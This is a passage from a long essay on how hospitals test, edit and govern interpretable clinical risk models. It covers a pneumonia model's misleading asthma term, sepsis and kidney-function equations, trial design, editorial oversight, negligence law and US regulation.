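For patients with asthma, treatment goes from 1 (admitted) to 0 (sent home), and admission changes the risk of death by 6% − 20% = −14 percentage points. The death rate therefore rises by −1 × −14 = 14 points to 20%, and the old prediction of 6% is far too low. If a model is well calibrated on the old data and remains so in use, the change in treatment multiplied by the effect of treatment must be zero for every group. This means doctors either haven't changed whom they treat or have changed it only where treatment has no effect. Van Amsterdam and colleagues conclude that such a model is useless for deciding on treatment.

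That conclusion is too strong for pneumonia admission. The 1990s project was meant to send home patients who would do just as well there, so unchanged death rates would have been a success. A hospital with this aim can usefully check the model's calibration among the patients it has newly started to send home. If the model predicted that 6% of them would die and 20% did, they needed to be admitted.

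Van Amsterdam and colleagues note that American and European regulators recommend monitoring medical AI after its release, but mainly for predictive performance. They would rather focus on which treatments patients receive and what happens to those patients. They warn that simply comparing the periods before and after a model is introduced can also mislead, because other policies may change at the same time. Their table has limits, since few hospitals have ever treated everyone alike and real models have many features. They leave those cases to future work.

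### An outcome that doctors decide

Wang and colleagues reported in 2022 that the edited sepsis model would be adapted for use in a large hospital. The model predicts whether a child will be treated for sepsis, so if doctors respond to its warnings by treating more children, those warnings will appear in the records as correct predictions.

Suppose that smoothing a dip in the temperature curve causes the model to flag 20 more children, and doctors treat 15 of them because of the flag. Each of those 15 treatments will count as a correct prediction, even if none of the children had sepsis. The AUC would therefore rise the more often doctors followed the model's advice, even when the advice was wrong.

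A fair test needs an outcome that the model's output can't produce. Specialists who don't know the model's predictions could review each child's later records and decide whether the child had sepsis. The hospital could also count deaths, admissions to intensive care and courses of antibiotics that turned out to be unnecessary. The antibiotic count matters because the physician who edited the curves accepted more false alarms in order to miss fewer cases, and a test should measure how much unnecessary treatment those false alarms cause.

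### Estimating the risk at home from records

Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend that researchers who want to improve treatment decisions build a different kind of model, one that predicts the outcome under a given treatment. For pneumonia, it would estimate the same patient's risk if admitted and if sent home. Researchers can sometimes build such a model from existing records, provided doctors have treated similar patients both ways.

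Suppose a group of hospitals has records of 1,000 pneumonia patients with asthma, and that doctors sent some of them home.

| Illness on arrival (invented figures) | Patients | Sent home | Died after going home |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 600 | 300 | 9 (3%) |
| Severe | 400 | 20 | 6 (30%) |

Of the 320 patients who went home, 15 died, or 4.7%. Going home looks safe only because nearly all of them were mildly ill. To estimate the death rate if everyone went home, a researcher multiplies each severity group's death rate at home by its share of all 1,000 patients and adds the results: 0.6 × 3% + 0.4 × 30% = 13.8%. An editor could then raise the asthma term to match this estimate, which would be much better supported than a guess.

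The most demanding of the calculation's three conditions is that the records contain everything that influenced both the doctors' decision and the patient's chance of dying. If doctors chose those 20 severely ill patients because they looked healthier than their test results indicated, the true risk for the other 380 is above 30%, and the calculated 13.8% is too low. Researchers can adjust for illness on arrival, previous intensive care, inhaled steroids and many other features, but no statistical test can confirm that they have adjusted for enough. The values must also date from before the decision, and some in the pneumonia database did not.

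The calculation also requires that doctors sent home some patients of every kind. They sent home only 20 severely ill patients, so allowing for chance alone, the true death rate for that group could be anywhere from about 12% to 54%, and the overall rate anywhere from 7% to 24%. If doctors had sent none of them home, the calculation would work only by assuming that some other group resembles them.

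Finally, "sent home" has to mean roughly the same thing for every patient. Going home with oxygen and a daily visit from a nurse is a different treatment from going home with a packet of tablets, and an estimate that combines the two doesn't describe either.

These conditions are hardest to meet for the patients who prompted the edit. The doctors on the pneumonia project remembered admitting patients with asthma at once. If they remembered correctly, their hospitals' records contain very few comparable patients who were treated at home. Hospitals that treated more of these patients at home would be a better source of data.

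### Running the edited model silently

Before anyone acts on an edited model, a hospital can run it silently. The software scores new patients as they arrive, but doctors don't see the scores and treat everyone as usual, so a bad edit can't hurt anyone.

Running the edited model silently, without showing doctors its output, shows how many decisions the edit would change. Suppose a hospital treats 1,000 patients with pneumonia a year, 80 of them have asthma, and the edit would bring 12 of the 80 above the admission threshold. Physicians can read those 12 patients' records and judge whether the extra admissions make sense. They can also check whether doctors would have admitted all 12 anyway. If so, the edit mostly makes the model match what doctors already do.

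It can also expose technical faults. The pneumonia model was trained on records that stored normal heart rates as zero, so a hospital that fed it true heart rates would find out within days that something was wrong.

But silent running can't show what would happen to patients if doctors followed the model. If doctors keep admitting everyone with asthma, those patients will keep doing well, and the unedited model will again look more accurate than the edited one. Silent running can check the software and the size of the change, but a hospital that used it to judge whether an edit helps patients would often reject good edits.

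### How large a trial would have to be

Like the pneumonia researchers of the 1990s, van Amsterdam and colleagues favour randomizing which doctors get the model, a design called a cluster randomized trial. Researchers then compare outcomes between patients whose doctors got the model and patients whose doctors didn't, whether or not the doctors followed its advice. The comparison measures the model's whole effect on patients, including the effect of how doctors react to it.

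This design works well for testing a whole model but badly for testing a single edit. In the example above, the edit changes the decision for 12 of every 1,000 patients. If admission lowers each of those patients' risk of death by 14 percentage points, as it does for patients with asthma in the invented hospital, the edit prevents fewer than two deaths per 1,000 patients. If about 10% of all patients die, a trial would need roughly 500,000 patients in each arm to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. A trial that randomized hospitals would need even more, because patients at the same hospital tend to resemble each other.

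Researchers could instead randomize only the patients on whom the two versions of the model disagree. If 20% of those sent home and 6% of those admitted died, about 90 patients in each group would be enough to detect the difference. Fifteen hospitals that each see 12 such patients a year could finish the trial in a year.

How strongly the earlier objection to randomizing admission applies here depends on what the hospital does now. If it admits everyone with asthma, the trial would take beds away from patients who would otherwise have had them. If it already follows the unedited model and sends these patients home, the trial would give half of them a bed and leave nobody worse off than before. The second trial is easier to defend, although a hospital with good reason to suspect that following its model is killing people should stop immediately rather than wait for a trial.

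In a trial of this kind, staff would also monitor the patients at home closely and bring them back to the hospital if they got worse. That would protect the patients, but it would also make home safer than it is after an ordinary discharge, so a good result would apply only to hospitals that offered the same support.

### Trials of pneumonia admission tools

Large trials of tools that advise on pneumonia admission have tested whole tools rather than single edits. Still, they show how much such advice changes practice and how hard it is to measure harm to patients who go home.

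The CAPITAL trial, published in 2000, randomized Canadian hospitals to usual care or a set care pathway in which nurses calculated each patient's Pneumonia Severity Index by hand. Dean, Vines and colleagues (2022) report in *A Pragmatic, Stepped-Wedge, Cluster-controlled Clinical Trial* that treatment at home increased by 18% and mortality stayed at about 5%. They add that CAPITAL excluded patients with severe pneumonia and many with other illnesses, so it gives little information about people whose low scores might be misleading.

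In a later trial, EDCAP, hospitals introduced a guideline based on the same index with one of three levels of effort. Treatment at home rose by 23% in the hospitals that made a moderate or strong effort. The trial reported mortality only for high-risk patients, and it stayed at about 9%. A fifth of eligible patients did not enroll.

Dean and colleagues ran the largest of these studies on their own tool, ePNa. The software runs inside the electronic health record of Intermountain Healthcare, a hospital group based in Utah. It collects a patient's results, estimates the risk of death within 30 days, and recommends home, a ward or intensive care. A predicted risk of 5% or more is one of its criteria for recommending admission. It also advises on tests and antibiotics.

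The group introduced ePNa at 16 hospitals in six clusters, one cluster every two months from December 2017. In this stepped-wedge design, every hospital eventually gets the tool, and those still waiting for it serve as a comparison for those that have it. An earlier study had found lower mortality at hospitals where doctors had the tool, so the group had promised to start with the hospitals that had gone without it in that study and did not randomize the order.

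| | Before ePNa | After ePNa |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 4,536 | 2,312 |
| Median age | 68 | 63 |
| Died within 30 days | 8.6% | 4.8% |
| Treated at home | 29.2% | 46.9% |
| Sent to intensive care | 13.5% | 6.1% |
| Sent home, then admitted within 7 days | 5.2% | 6.1% |
| Sent home, then died within 30 days (adjusted for severity) | 1.4% | 2.0% |

After adjustment for severity, the odds of death were 38% lower once the tool was in place. Some of the raw fall in mortality occurred because patients in the later period were younger and less ill. Dean and colleagues estimated that these differences would have lowered mortality by 1.4 percentage points, compared with the 3.8 points they observed. They mention that Utah has a young and fast-growing population, but that hardly explains why the median age fell by five years in so short a time. Doctors may have begun to diagnose milder cases, and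 if so, the adjustment might not have captured the whole difference between the earlier and later patients.

The trial was too small to rule out an important harm to patients sent home. Dean and colleagues describe the increase in home treatment as safe because neither later admission nor death rose significantly. But the odds ratio for death was 1.4, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.72 to 2.72, so the true effect could range from a fall of more than a quarter in the odds of death to a near tripling.

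The improvement was greatest among patients who went straight to intensive care, whose adjusted mortality fell from 15.0% to 7.4%. Patients also received antibiotics about nine minutes sooner, and doctors more often chose the recommended ones. The trial can't separate the effects of these changes from those of the admission advice. Even if ePNa saved many lives, that doesn't show that every part of its risk score is right. A trial of an edited pneumonia model would face the same difficulty if the hospital changed anything else at the same time.

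Intermountain also planned to test ePNa at another institution with a different electronic record system. Tundra Space's copy of the trial's registry entry gives dates from February 2025 to June 2026. Such a test matters for any tool, because how well its advice works in one hospital group may depend on the staff there and on the care available to patients at home.

### When doctors reject the advice

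The harm from a bad curve depends on how often doctors follow the model. In the ePNa trial, doctors used the tool for 67% of eligible patients, with a rate of 69% at the six larger hospitals and 36% at the ten smaller ones.

Jones, Collingridge and colleagues (2019), in *CDS in a Learning Health Care System*, studied doctors' rejections of advice from an earlier version of the tool at four emergency departments. Over a year, the tool recommended a place of care for 1,722 patient visits. Doctors rejected 16% of these recommendations, and in 84% of those rejections they chose a higher level of care than it had recommended. When it recommended sending the patient home, they rejected the advice 24% of the time.

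The doctors gave reasons that the tool could not detect. Some patients might have had a different illness. Others were too frail to manage at home, were homeless or couldn't easily get back to a doctor. Jones and colleagues note that a doctor needs to know how likely a patient is to do badly if sent home, and that a prediction of death within 30 days is an imperfect substitute. The asthma problem came from the same mismatch, and the doctors in these four departments were using their own judgment to correct for it.

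Doctors could reduce the harm from an uncorrected asthma term by overriding the model, but they would probably not remove it entirely. In the invented hospital, following the unedited model leads to 14 extra deaths per 100 patients with asthma. If doctors rejected 24% of the model's recommendations to send patients home, choosing the patients at random, about 11 of those deaths would still happen. If the rejections were mostly for patients with asthma, doctors could avoid nearly all of the deaths, and an edit would add little.

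A hospital can find out which of these is true, because software can record every rejection. A cluster of rejections among patients with asthma would suggest that the curve is wrong, or at least that doctors believe it is. Doctors' written reasons would help show which, although Jones and colleagues caution that people don't always know or admit why they made a decision. Doctors left a written reason only 53% of the time when they rejected the recommended place of care. A satisfaction survey would be a poor substitute for these records, because in this study doctors who found the tool more useful were *less* likely to follow its advice on where to treat patients.

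When doctors instead send home patients whom a model would have admitted, their decisions provide rarer evidence of how such patients do at home. In the ePNa trial, doctors sent home 24.2% of the patients who met the tool's criteria for admission to a ward, up from 15.1% before the tool was introduced. Of those sent home, 7.2% died within 30 days, compared with 0.46% of the patients whom the tool would have sent home.

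This is direct evidence that the tool's criteria separate people who are safe at home from those who are not. It doesn't show that admission would have saved the 7.2%, since some of them might have died in hospital too. Dean reviewed a random sample of 52 of these patients. Doctors had used the tool for only 10 of them, so most were not strictly overrides. Of the 34 who were short of oxygen, 22 went home with an oxygen supply. Reportedly, 20 of the 52 had refused hospital admission that their doctor recommended.

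Because of those details, a column marked "discharged" is not enough to estimate risk at home. A patient who refuses admission may be dying and want to be at home, or may feel well enough to leave. To set the value of an asthma term using discharged patients, researchers would need to know who refused admission, who had oxygen and who had somebody to look after them.

### An edit to kidney function that researchers have followed

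The largest edit with measured effects is the removal of race from the equations that estimate kidney function. According to ConsultantLive, the old adjustment raised Black patients' estimated kidney function, or eGFR, by about 16–18%, which made their kidneys appear healthier. In the United States, people who aren't yet on dialysis start accruing waiting time for a transplant when their eGFR falls to 20 or below. A Black patient with an eGFR of 18 on an equation without race would have scored about 21 with the adjustment, and so would not have started accruing waiting time.

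Removing the race adjustment without refitting the equation made the estimates less accurate for Black patients. *New Creatinine- and Cystatin C–Based Equations to Estimate GFR without Race* (Inker, Eneanya and colleagues, 2021) compared several equations with direct measurements of kidney function. The old equation overestimated Black patients' kidney function by a median of 3.7 units. With the race term deleted, it underestimated their function by 7.1 units. Refitting the whole equation without race reduced the underestimate to 3.6 units, about the same size as the original error but in the opposite direction.

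Deleting a term is the same kind of edit as setting the asthma term to zero, and here it nearly doubled the error for the group it was supposed to help. Retraining removed about half of that new error, but it also led to overestimates of kidney function in other patients. Researchers could measure these errors because they had direct measurements of kidney function to compare with the estimates. No such measurement exists for the risk that patients with asthma would face at home.

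Even so, an estimate of kidney function that is too low gets a patient onto the transplant list earlier, so accuracy alone can't show whether the change helped. The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which runs the American transplant system, banned equations with a race term in July 2022. The ban protected future patients but did not restore waiting time that others had already lost. *Early Trends in US Waitlist Outcomes under OPTN Waiting Time Modifications* (Lyden, Miller and colleagues, 2024) describes the remedy introduced in January 2023, which required transplant programmes to find Black candidates whom the old equations had delayed and give them the waiting time they had lost.

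In March 2026, Rohan Khazanchi and colleagues published a study of the policy covering 181,314 candidates, 31.1% of whom were Black. HealthDay reports that 21,119 people had received extra waiting time by June 2025. The median gain was 1.7 years, compared with a usual wait of three to five years, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Black patients' transplant rate rose by 5.3 per 1,000 listings immediately after the change and then levelled off.

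A one-time correction should produce a jump followed by a plateau, as patients with restored time reach the front of the queue. The study was not randomized, so something else that changed in early 2023 could have contributed. A separate national analysis, which CU Anschutz reports, also suggests that the correction had an effect. In the first year, 32% of Black candidates' listings received a change in waiting time, and those listings had a significantly higher rate of transplants from deceased donors.

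Many eligible patients still gained nothing. *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation* followed 274 Black patients at one transplant centre who qualified for restored waiting time. Only 109 received it. Another 104 lacked the laboratory records they needed to prove their case, 26 already had a transplant, 26 had come off the list and 9 had died. Those who benefited gained between one month and 21 years. Changing the formula was not enough to help many of the patients it had harmed, because they also needed old blood tests that hospitals had often not kept.

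The transplant network's plan for monitoring the change is a good example of how to test other edits. OPTN (2024) lists what the network would track among Black candidates, including how many join the waiting list before they need dialysis, how many receive a transplant, how long they wait and how many die waiting. Unlike an AUC, these measures follow the steps from the formula to a transplant, so they can show at which step an edit stops helping.

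Removing race from other equations can have the opposite effect on care. *Racial and Ethnic Bias in Risk Prediction Models for Colorectal Cancer Recurrence* (Khor and colleagues, 2023) compared models that predict whether bowel cancer will return after surgery. The model without race or ethnicity missed a larger share of recurrences among minority patients than among white patients, and including those features reduced the gap. The error that remains after the kidney function edit tends to bring Black patients closer to a transplant, whereas the error in the cancer model makes minority patients look safer than they are. A doctor who relies on the cancer score may therefore order fewer of the follow-up scans that would find a recurrence early.

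## Who should make the edit and who answers for it

The transplant network could ban race terms from kidney function equations because every American transplant programme has to follow its rules. Nobody has similar authority over pneumonia or sepsis models. A university may have trained the model, a company may have sold it to the hospital, and the physician who notices a strange curve in its explanation may work for neither.

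### Three arrangements

Wang and colleagues report that the physician who trained the sepsis model also edited it, on a call with researchers. In the pneumonia case, a researcher made the edits with a physician on the call. In Münster, two senior physicians and the model's developer decided together.

The arrangements differ in who could have stopped a bad edit. The researchers on the sepsis call could question how the software worked, but they had little basis to dispute a claim about children's physiology. The physician on the pneumonia call knew medicine, but other doctors had treated the patients more than thirty years earlier, at 78 hospitals. Probably no one on the call could remember how those hospitals had handled asthma.

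The Münster team knew its own wards and databases. Unlike the other editors, it could only keep or remove a curve, not redraw it. That rule stops a team from entering a made-up number, but removing a curve can still leave a group's predicted risk too low.

An ethics board approved the Münster study, but Hegselmann and colleagues don't mention anyone outside the team who had to approve each removal. Wang and colleagues don't mention anyone in that role either, and neither paper describes a patient taking part. That is acceptable in research on old records, but before a hospital uses an edited model on patients, someone who didn't make the edit should have the power to reject it.

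### What each possible editor knows and wants

| Editor | Knows best | Interest that could distort an edit | Patients an error reaches | Who can correct it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treating physician | Their own patients and how the ward works | Getting a bed for a current patient; avoiding blame for a death at home | Everyone the hospital scores | Colleagues, if they hear of it |
| Hospital committee | Local care, local data and the supply of beds | Costs, crowding and lawsuits | Everyone the hospital scores | The hospital's board, regulators and courts |
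| Data scientists | The model's terms and the training data | Good test scores and a finished project | Everyone scored by that version | Clinicians, if they can see the change |
| Vendor | The design, and results from many hospitals | Sales and protection from liability | Patients of every customer | Regulators, and customers who complain |
| Professional society | Research from many hospitals | Members' income, status and habits | Patients across a country | The society's next guideline, perhaps years later |

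An editor whose changes affect more hospitals can do more harm but is also better placed to detect it. Suppose a bad edit raises the risk of death for patients with asthma by one percentage point. A hospital that treats 80 of these patients a year would have about one extra death, too few to distinguish from chance. A vendor that made the same edit for 300 such hospitals would cause about 240 extra deaths a year. No single hospital would notice, but the vendor could find the pattern if the hospitals sent it their outcomes.

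The treating physician is often the first to suspect a problem with the model, but is a poor choice to edit it alone. The temptation to do so is greatest when a patient scores just below the admission threshold. The physician should then override the score, admit the patient and propose the edit afterwards, so that the hospital can judge the edit when no patient's admission depends on it.

Data scientists already edit models in other industries, and they divide the work in different ways. A participant in Wang and colleagues' study described a company where a legal compliance team inspects a model's behaviour and decides which features stay. Another participant had written a program that automatically smooths curves, forces some of them to rise and removes the effect of missing values. In the pneumonia model, that program would delete the useful signal in a missing blood urea nitrogen result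 without any clinician having decided to do so.

A vendor can't easily know that one customer's laboratory changed its clotting test in 2019. The reverse problem also occurs when developers apply one hospital's edit to another hospital's model. Hegselmann and colleagues retrained their model on 19,108 intensive care stays at a hospital in Boston, using only the features kept after the inspection in Münster. The Boston version therefore had no clotting-test curves, although the change that justified removing them had happened in Germany. It did almost as well as a black-box model with the same features (an AUC of 0.760 against 0.772), but this comparison can't show whether the clotting test would have helped.

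Asthma is different because, if doctors in most hospitals admit patients with asthma quickly, most hospitals' records will contain the same misleading pattern. It makes little sense for each hospital to discover it separately. A society of lung specialists could review the research, warn hospitals about the pattern and recommend how to handle it. Each hospital would still have to check that its own model contains the pattern before changing the model.

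The hospital committee seems best placed to take responsibility for an edit. Physicians would propose changes, data scientists would measure their effects, and a professional society would advise on patterns that many hospitals share. The committee can track which patients gain or lose beds, but it also has an interest in costs. A hospital short of beds could lower the scores of an expensive group and call the change a correction, which is a reason to include people who don't answer to the hospital's managers.

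### A place for patients

Interests differ even over a single patient. Yu and colleagues describe a 14-year-old boy who is short but has no clear hormone deficiency. His doctor must decide whether to prescribe growth hormone. The boy may think a possible two centimetres worth the injections, while the doctor weighs rare side effects against little or no gain. The insurer and the drug maker may each disagree with both of them.

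Patients with asthma can't say what number the model's asthma term should have, but they can say whether they recognize the start of a bad attack, how long an ambulance takes to reach them, and whether they have inhalers and someone at home at night. These facts bear on their risk at home. Patients can also say how much they mind a hospital stay, which bears on the admission threshold.

Yu and colleagues describe the nominal group technique, a method for collecting such views. Participants write down their preferences alone, then share and discuss them, and then vote. Writing first keeps a confident speaker from deciding everyone's answer. The vote still doesn't represent everyone in the group, so a patient who disagrees with it needs the right to refuse a bed.

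A panel of only patients with asthma would have its own bias. People who lose beds because of an asthma edit don't know it, and they have no association to speak for them. If a hospital invites patients who would benefit from an edit, it should also invite patients from the group that would lose beds. Wang and colleagues plan to involve people affected by edited models in developing guidelines for editing.

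### Overriding for a patient, editing for strangers

A doctor who overrides a score must answer to one patient, who can ask for the reason, disagree, or call back if their breathing gets worse. If the doctor is wrong, the harm is mostly limited to that patient, and the doctor may learn of it by the next morning.

A physician who edits the model decides for people who haven't fallen ill yet. Those people can't object beforehand, and most will never learn about the decision. The physician also can't make exceptions when editing for individual patients, such as someone who lives alone.

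Patients expect their doctor to press their case, but whoever edits the risk model owes equal concern to the patient who gains a bed, the patient who loses one and the patient who catches an infection after being admitted.

Editing the model also changes how mistakes add up. If 50 doctors use their own judgement about asthma, some will admit too many patients and others too few, and some of these errors will cancel out across the hospital. A mistaken edit gives all 50 doctors the same error. But an edited model treats similar patients alike, whereas overrides make a patient's chance of admission depend on who is on duty.

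The line between deciding for one patient and setting a policy isn't always clear. A doctor who overrides the score for every patient with asthma has an unwritten policy. Once a hospital has seen the dip in the asthma curve, leaving it in place is also a decision about strangers, so the moral difference is no argument for leaving a model alone. It means that whoever decides to edit the model or leave it unchanged owes a justification that the affected strangers could examine.

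In the 1990s, Norman Daniels and James Sabin proposed four conditions for such a justification, with insurers that limit which treatments they pay for in mind. The decision and its reasons must be public. The reasons must be ones that fair-minded people would accept as relevant to meeting patients' needs with limited resources. People must be able to challenge the decision, and the organisation must revise it in light of new evidence. Finally, someone must enforce the other three conditions.

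A hospital could meet the conditions for an edit by publishing a short notice of the change, inviting appeals from patients and staff, and setting a date to review it. As a reason for the edit, "Patients with asthma received extra care in the past" would pass the test of relevance, but "Patients with asthma cost us more" would not. An override usually does not need to meet these conditions, because the doctor can explain it at the bedside.

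### What logs, checks and second reviews can prevent

Wang and colleagues' software keeps an edit history with a message for each change, and users have to examine and confirm every change before they save the final model. One of the seven data scientists said that auditors at their company could use this history, but also worried that the software made editing too easy: "Anyone behind the model can just add whatever relationship they want."

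The log wouldn't stop that. The software automatically describes what changed, and adding a reason is optional. A useful entry would include the names of the editor and the approver, the claim about patients, the evidence for it, the number of patients whose admission decision changes, and the finding that would lead the hospital to withdraw the edit. Someone who can't name such a finding probably isn't treating the claim as a testable hypothesis.

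The Münster team recorded the problems it found with every curve and published the list with its code, so a reader can spot the paper's inconsistency about the hematocrit curve. A log is useful for catching this kind of mistake but much worse for catching a plausible but false reason, because "doctors gave these patients intensive care" reads the same whether or not they did.

Subgroup checks can show that an edit mainly affects one group, but not whether it helps that group, because the recorded outcomes come from past care. For example, the software showed that the patients over 100 were disproportionately women, so an edit for that age range would fall mainly on women. Small numbers also limit these checks. If none of 28 patients had died, the true death rate for similar patients could still be as high as 10%.

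A hospital can restore the old curve in a moment, but it can't undo a death or an infection that happened while the edit was in use. To find the patients affected, it has to store the version of the model that produced each prediction. The kidney correction did not help many people because their old laboratory results were missing, and a hospital that overwrites its old scores would have a similar problem.

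A second review helps only if the reviewers make different errors. Suppose each of two physicians misses 30% of bad edits. If their errors are independent, both will miss 9%. If they miss edits because they learned the same mistaken belief in medical school, as many doctors once did about beta blockers, both will miss nearly the same 30%. A reviewer should therefore write down a verdict before hearing the editor's, and at least one reviewer should come from outside the project. The Münster doctors agreed so little about which terms to include that disagreement will be common, and the hospital needs a rule for resolving it. Keeping the model out of admission decisions until the dispute is settled is safer than letting the more senior physician decide.

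Wang and colleagues call for research on how to audit and regulate model editing. They also planned to track the edited sepsis model's performance in a large hospital over time, which would test the edits in a way that reviewing a log cannot.

### Negligence when a doctor follows, rejects or changes a model

Under negligence law, a doctor is liable for injuring a patient by giving worse care than a reasonably competent doctor would have given. In England, a doctor is generally not negligent if a responsible body of medical opinion supports the practice they followed and that opinion withstands logical analysis.

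Nicholson Price, Sara Gerke and Glenn Cohen applied American law to medical AI in *Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence* (2019). They considered the combinations of good or bad advice and a doctor's decision to follow or reject it. The patient is harmed in four of these cases.

| The model recommends | The doctor | Why the patient came to harm | Is the doctor likely to be liable? |
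|---|---|---|---|
| Standard care | Rejects the advice | Standard care was right | Yes |
| Standard care | Follows the advice | Standard care was wrong for this patient | No |
| Unusual care | Follows the advice | The advice was wrong | Yes |
| Unusual care | Rejects the advice | The advice was right | No |

The doctor is liable in the two cases where care departed from the standard, whatever the model recommended. Price and colleagues concluded that doctors are safest using AI to confirm what they would have done anyway, though this wastes much of AI's value. They expected the standard of care to change as doctors adopt AI.

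If standard care is to admit a patient with asthma and fairly severe pneumonia, a doctor who follows the unedited model and sends the patient home could face a negligence claim that a doctor who overrode it would not. The model's score would be a weak defence, especially if anyone could have opened the model and seen that it counted asthma as lowering the patient's risk.

Juries may be more lenient towards doctors who use AI than the table suggests. Kevin Tobia, Aileen Nielsen and Alexander Stremitzer tested this in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021), with 2,000 American adults who read about a doctor whose decision had harmed a patient. Accepting AI advice to give standard care protected the doctor, but rejecting advice to give unusual care and giving standard care instead did not offer similar protection. The researchers concluded that liability law might encourage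 doctors to use such tools. Yu and colleagues noted in 2024 that legal scholars were still working out what happens when a doctor overrides AI because of a patient's values.

None of this work deals with a doctor who changes the model, and courts have little experience to draw on. Michelle Mello and Neel Guha, in *Understanding Liability Risk from Using Health Care Artificial Intelligence Tools* (2024), found only about fifty American cases of physical injury involving any kind of software in health care. Some plaintiffs sued hospitals for choosing or maintaining the software badly.

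A claim over a bad edit would probably also be brought against the hospital. A malpractice claim against a doctor normally requires a treating relationship, and the editor usually has none with the person who is later harmed. Hospitals are liable for their employees' mistakes at work, and in some American states they have duties of their own. In *Thompson v. Nason Hospital* (1991), Pennsylvania's supreme court included among these a duty to adopt and enforce adequate rules and policies for patient care. An edited admission model works much like such a policy.

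Fear of lawsuits encourages edits that raise risk scores, because few patients sue over a needless admission, which will often have been standard care anyway. A committee that listens mainly to its lawyers will therefore tend to favour the same edits as physicians who follow the do-no-harm argument, which will lead to more admissions.

A log also creates evidence. If it shows that a physician reported the asthma dip and the hospital did nothing for a year, a patient's lawyer will use it. Some hospitals might prefer not to look at their models, but choosing not to read a model they could have read may be just as hard to defend.

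### When an American regulator counts the model as a device

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, and software can be one. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance issued in January, explains which software escapes. To do so, a program must meet four criteria:

1. It doesn't process medical images, or signals and patterns from monitors and laboratory instruments.
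2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as a diagnosis or a single test result.
3. It supports a health professional's decision and doesn't direct it.
4. It lets the professional review the basis for a recommendation independently, so that they don't rely primarily on it.

A readable model has an advantage on the fourth criterion, but visible curves aren't enough. The FDA also recommends a plain-language account of the training data and the validation results, and a warning when inputs are missing or unexpected. In the pneumonia data, where a zero can mean a normal pulse or no recorded pulse, the software would have to show the doctor which it was.

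The guidance contains no example of a hand-edited model. An undisclosed edit would probably weaken the case for an exemption, because a doctor who sees a risk of 11.9% can't review the basis for that figure without knowing that a colleague set part of it by hand. The same reasoning supports showing the original and edited predictions side by side.

The FDA considers software that analyses a patient's information to detect sepsis and alert staff to be a device, because it produces a specific diagnostic output for an urgent decision. The FDA thinks people rely too heavily on automated advice when they have no time to consider anything else.

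The pneumonia model is harder to classify. FDA doesn't intend to enforce device rules against planning software that estimates the risk of death 90 days and one year after a lung transplant. It does intend to oversee software that predicts death in hospital from near real-time measurements and guides an immediate escalation of care. A doctor deciding on admission in an emergency department has more time than one treating septic shock, but less than a transplant team. National Law Review warns that FDA could regard many health care settings as time-critical. FDA's guidance isn't legally binding, so a hospital or vendor with a borderline model would benefit from asking FDA.

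If the model is a device, its maker can get advance permission for some changes through a predetermined change control plan, which FDA describes in guidance from December 2024. In the plan, the maker lists the changes it expects to make, the tests each change must pass, and the benefits and risks. Once FDA has authorized the plan, the maker can make those changes without a new application.

Such a plan suits retraining better than editing, because a physician usually thinks of an edit after seeing a curve, when it is too late to include it in the plan. A maker could still ask for permission to raise the asthma term within set limits. That plan would need an unusual test, because requiring the AUC on old records to hold steady could block a correct edit. The maker generally needs new clearance for a change outside the plan if it could significantly affect safety or effectiveness.

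### Discrimination and the disappearing label

American hospitals that receive federal money have a separate duty whether or not they edit a model. A regulation under Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, reproduced by the law firm Krieg DeVault, forbids them to discriminate by race, color, national origin, sex, age or disability through their use of "patient care decision support tools". They must also make reasonable efforts to identify tools whose inputs measure any of these traits and to reduce each tool's risk of discrimination.

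The definition of such tools is broad. McDermott's *Section 1557 patient care decision support tools* lists tools that assess health, recommend care or determine eligibility, and excludes those for tasks such as scheduling and staffing. The pneumonia model is clearly covered, since age is its most important feature. Asthma can also count as a disability under American law if it substantially limits breathing. A hospital that knows its model wrongly steers patients with asthma away from beds may therefore have a legal as well as a medical reason to act. It could edit the model or add a separate admission rule.

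The regulation doesn't forbid using age to predict risk, and it protects younger patients as well as older ones. If a hospital raises the scores of everyone over 100 and younger patients lose beds as a result, the hospital should be able to give a medical reason for that too.

What counts as a reasonable effort depends partly on the hospital. *HHS Extends the Antidiscrimination Provisions of the Affordable Care Act* quotes the US health department (HHS) as saying that small organisations must comply, but that its explanation of the rule takes size and resources into account. Regulators also consider whether a hospital has a process for evaluating its tools. According to National Law Review, this process may include asking the developer for information, reading the medical literature and analysing complaints. A committee that reviews edits and keeps a record would help a hospital show that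 it has such a process.

Two changes have narrowed the surrounding law without removing this duty. In October 2025, a federal court struck down the parts of the Section 1557 rule that extended it to gender identity. The Federal Register (2026) does not list the section on decision support tools among those parts, and the rest of the rule remains in force. In July 2026, HHS ended liability for unintended discriminatory effects under a different law, Title VI of the Civil Rights Act. The department did so without inviting public comment, according to LeadingAge's *HHS Eliminates Disparate Impact Provisions from Title VI Regulations*.

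Title VI covers race, color and national origin, so the change doesn't directly affect edits to how a model treats age or asthma. But it makes it less certain how HHS would respond to a model that unintentionally harms a racial group. The department says it will still treat statistical disparities as possible evidence of intentional discrimination.

Hospitals are also about to lose a source of information they would need for any of these checks. Since January 2025, vendors of federally certified health record software have had to give users 31 facts about each predictive tool they supply, in what is known as a model card. According to the blog post *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (Nonalgorithmic, 2026), these facts include who paid for the tool, what data it learned from, how well it performs and what its known limits are. *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in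 Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026) reports that a new rule from the federal office for health information technology eliminates model cards. The rule, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (ONC, 2026), takes effect around the end of December 2026.

A hospital can still demand the same facts in its contract, and should if it plans to edit the model. For example, a committee that didn't know all the training patients were inpatients couldn't tell that the model's predictions describe risk under past care.

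### Whether the hospital becomes the maker

The hospital can inherit a device maker's duties only if the model counts as a device under American law. If it does, whether the hospital inherits them depends on how much the edit changes. FDA's regulations define a remanufacturer as anyone who does something to a finished device that significantly changes its performance, safety specifications or intended use, and remanufacturers have many of a maker's duties. An edit that sends an extra dozen patients a year to a ward could arguably make the hospital a remanufacturer.

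Licensed practitioners who alter devices solely for use in their own practice are exempt from registration. This exemption fits a dentist who adapts an instrument better than it fits a hospital that changes the risk scores of thousands of people. FDA has seldom acted against hospitals over software for their own use, but a hospital shouldn't mistake that for permission.

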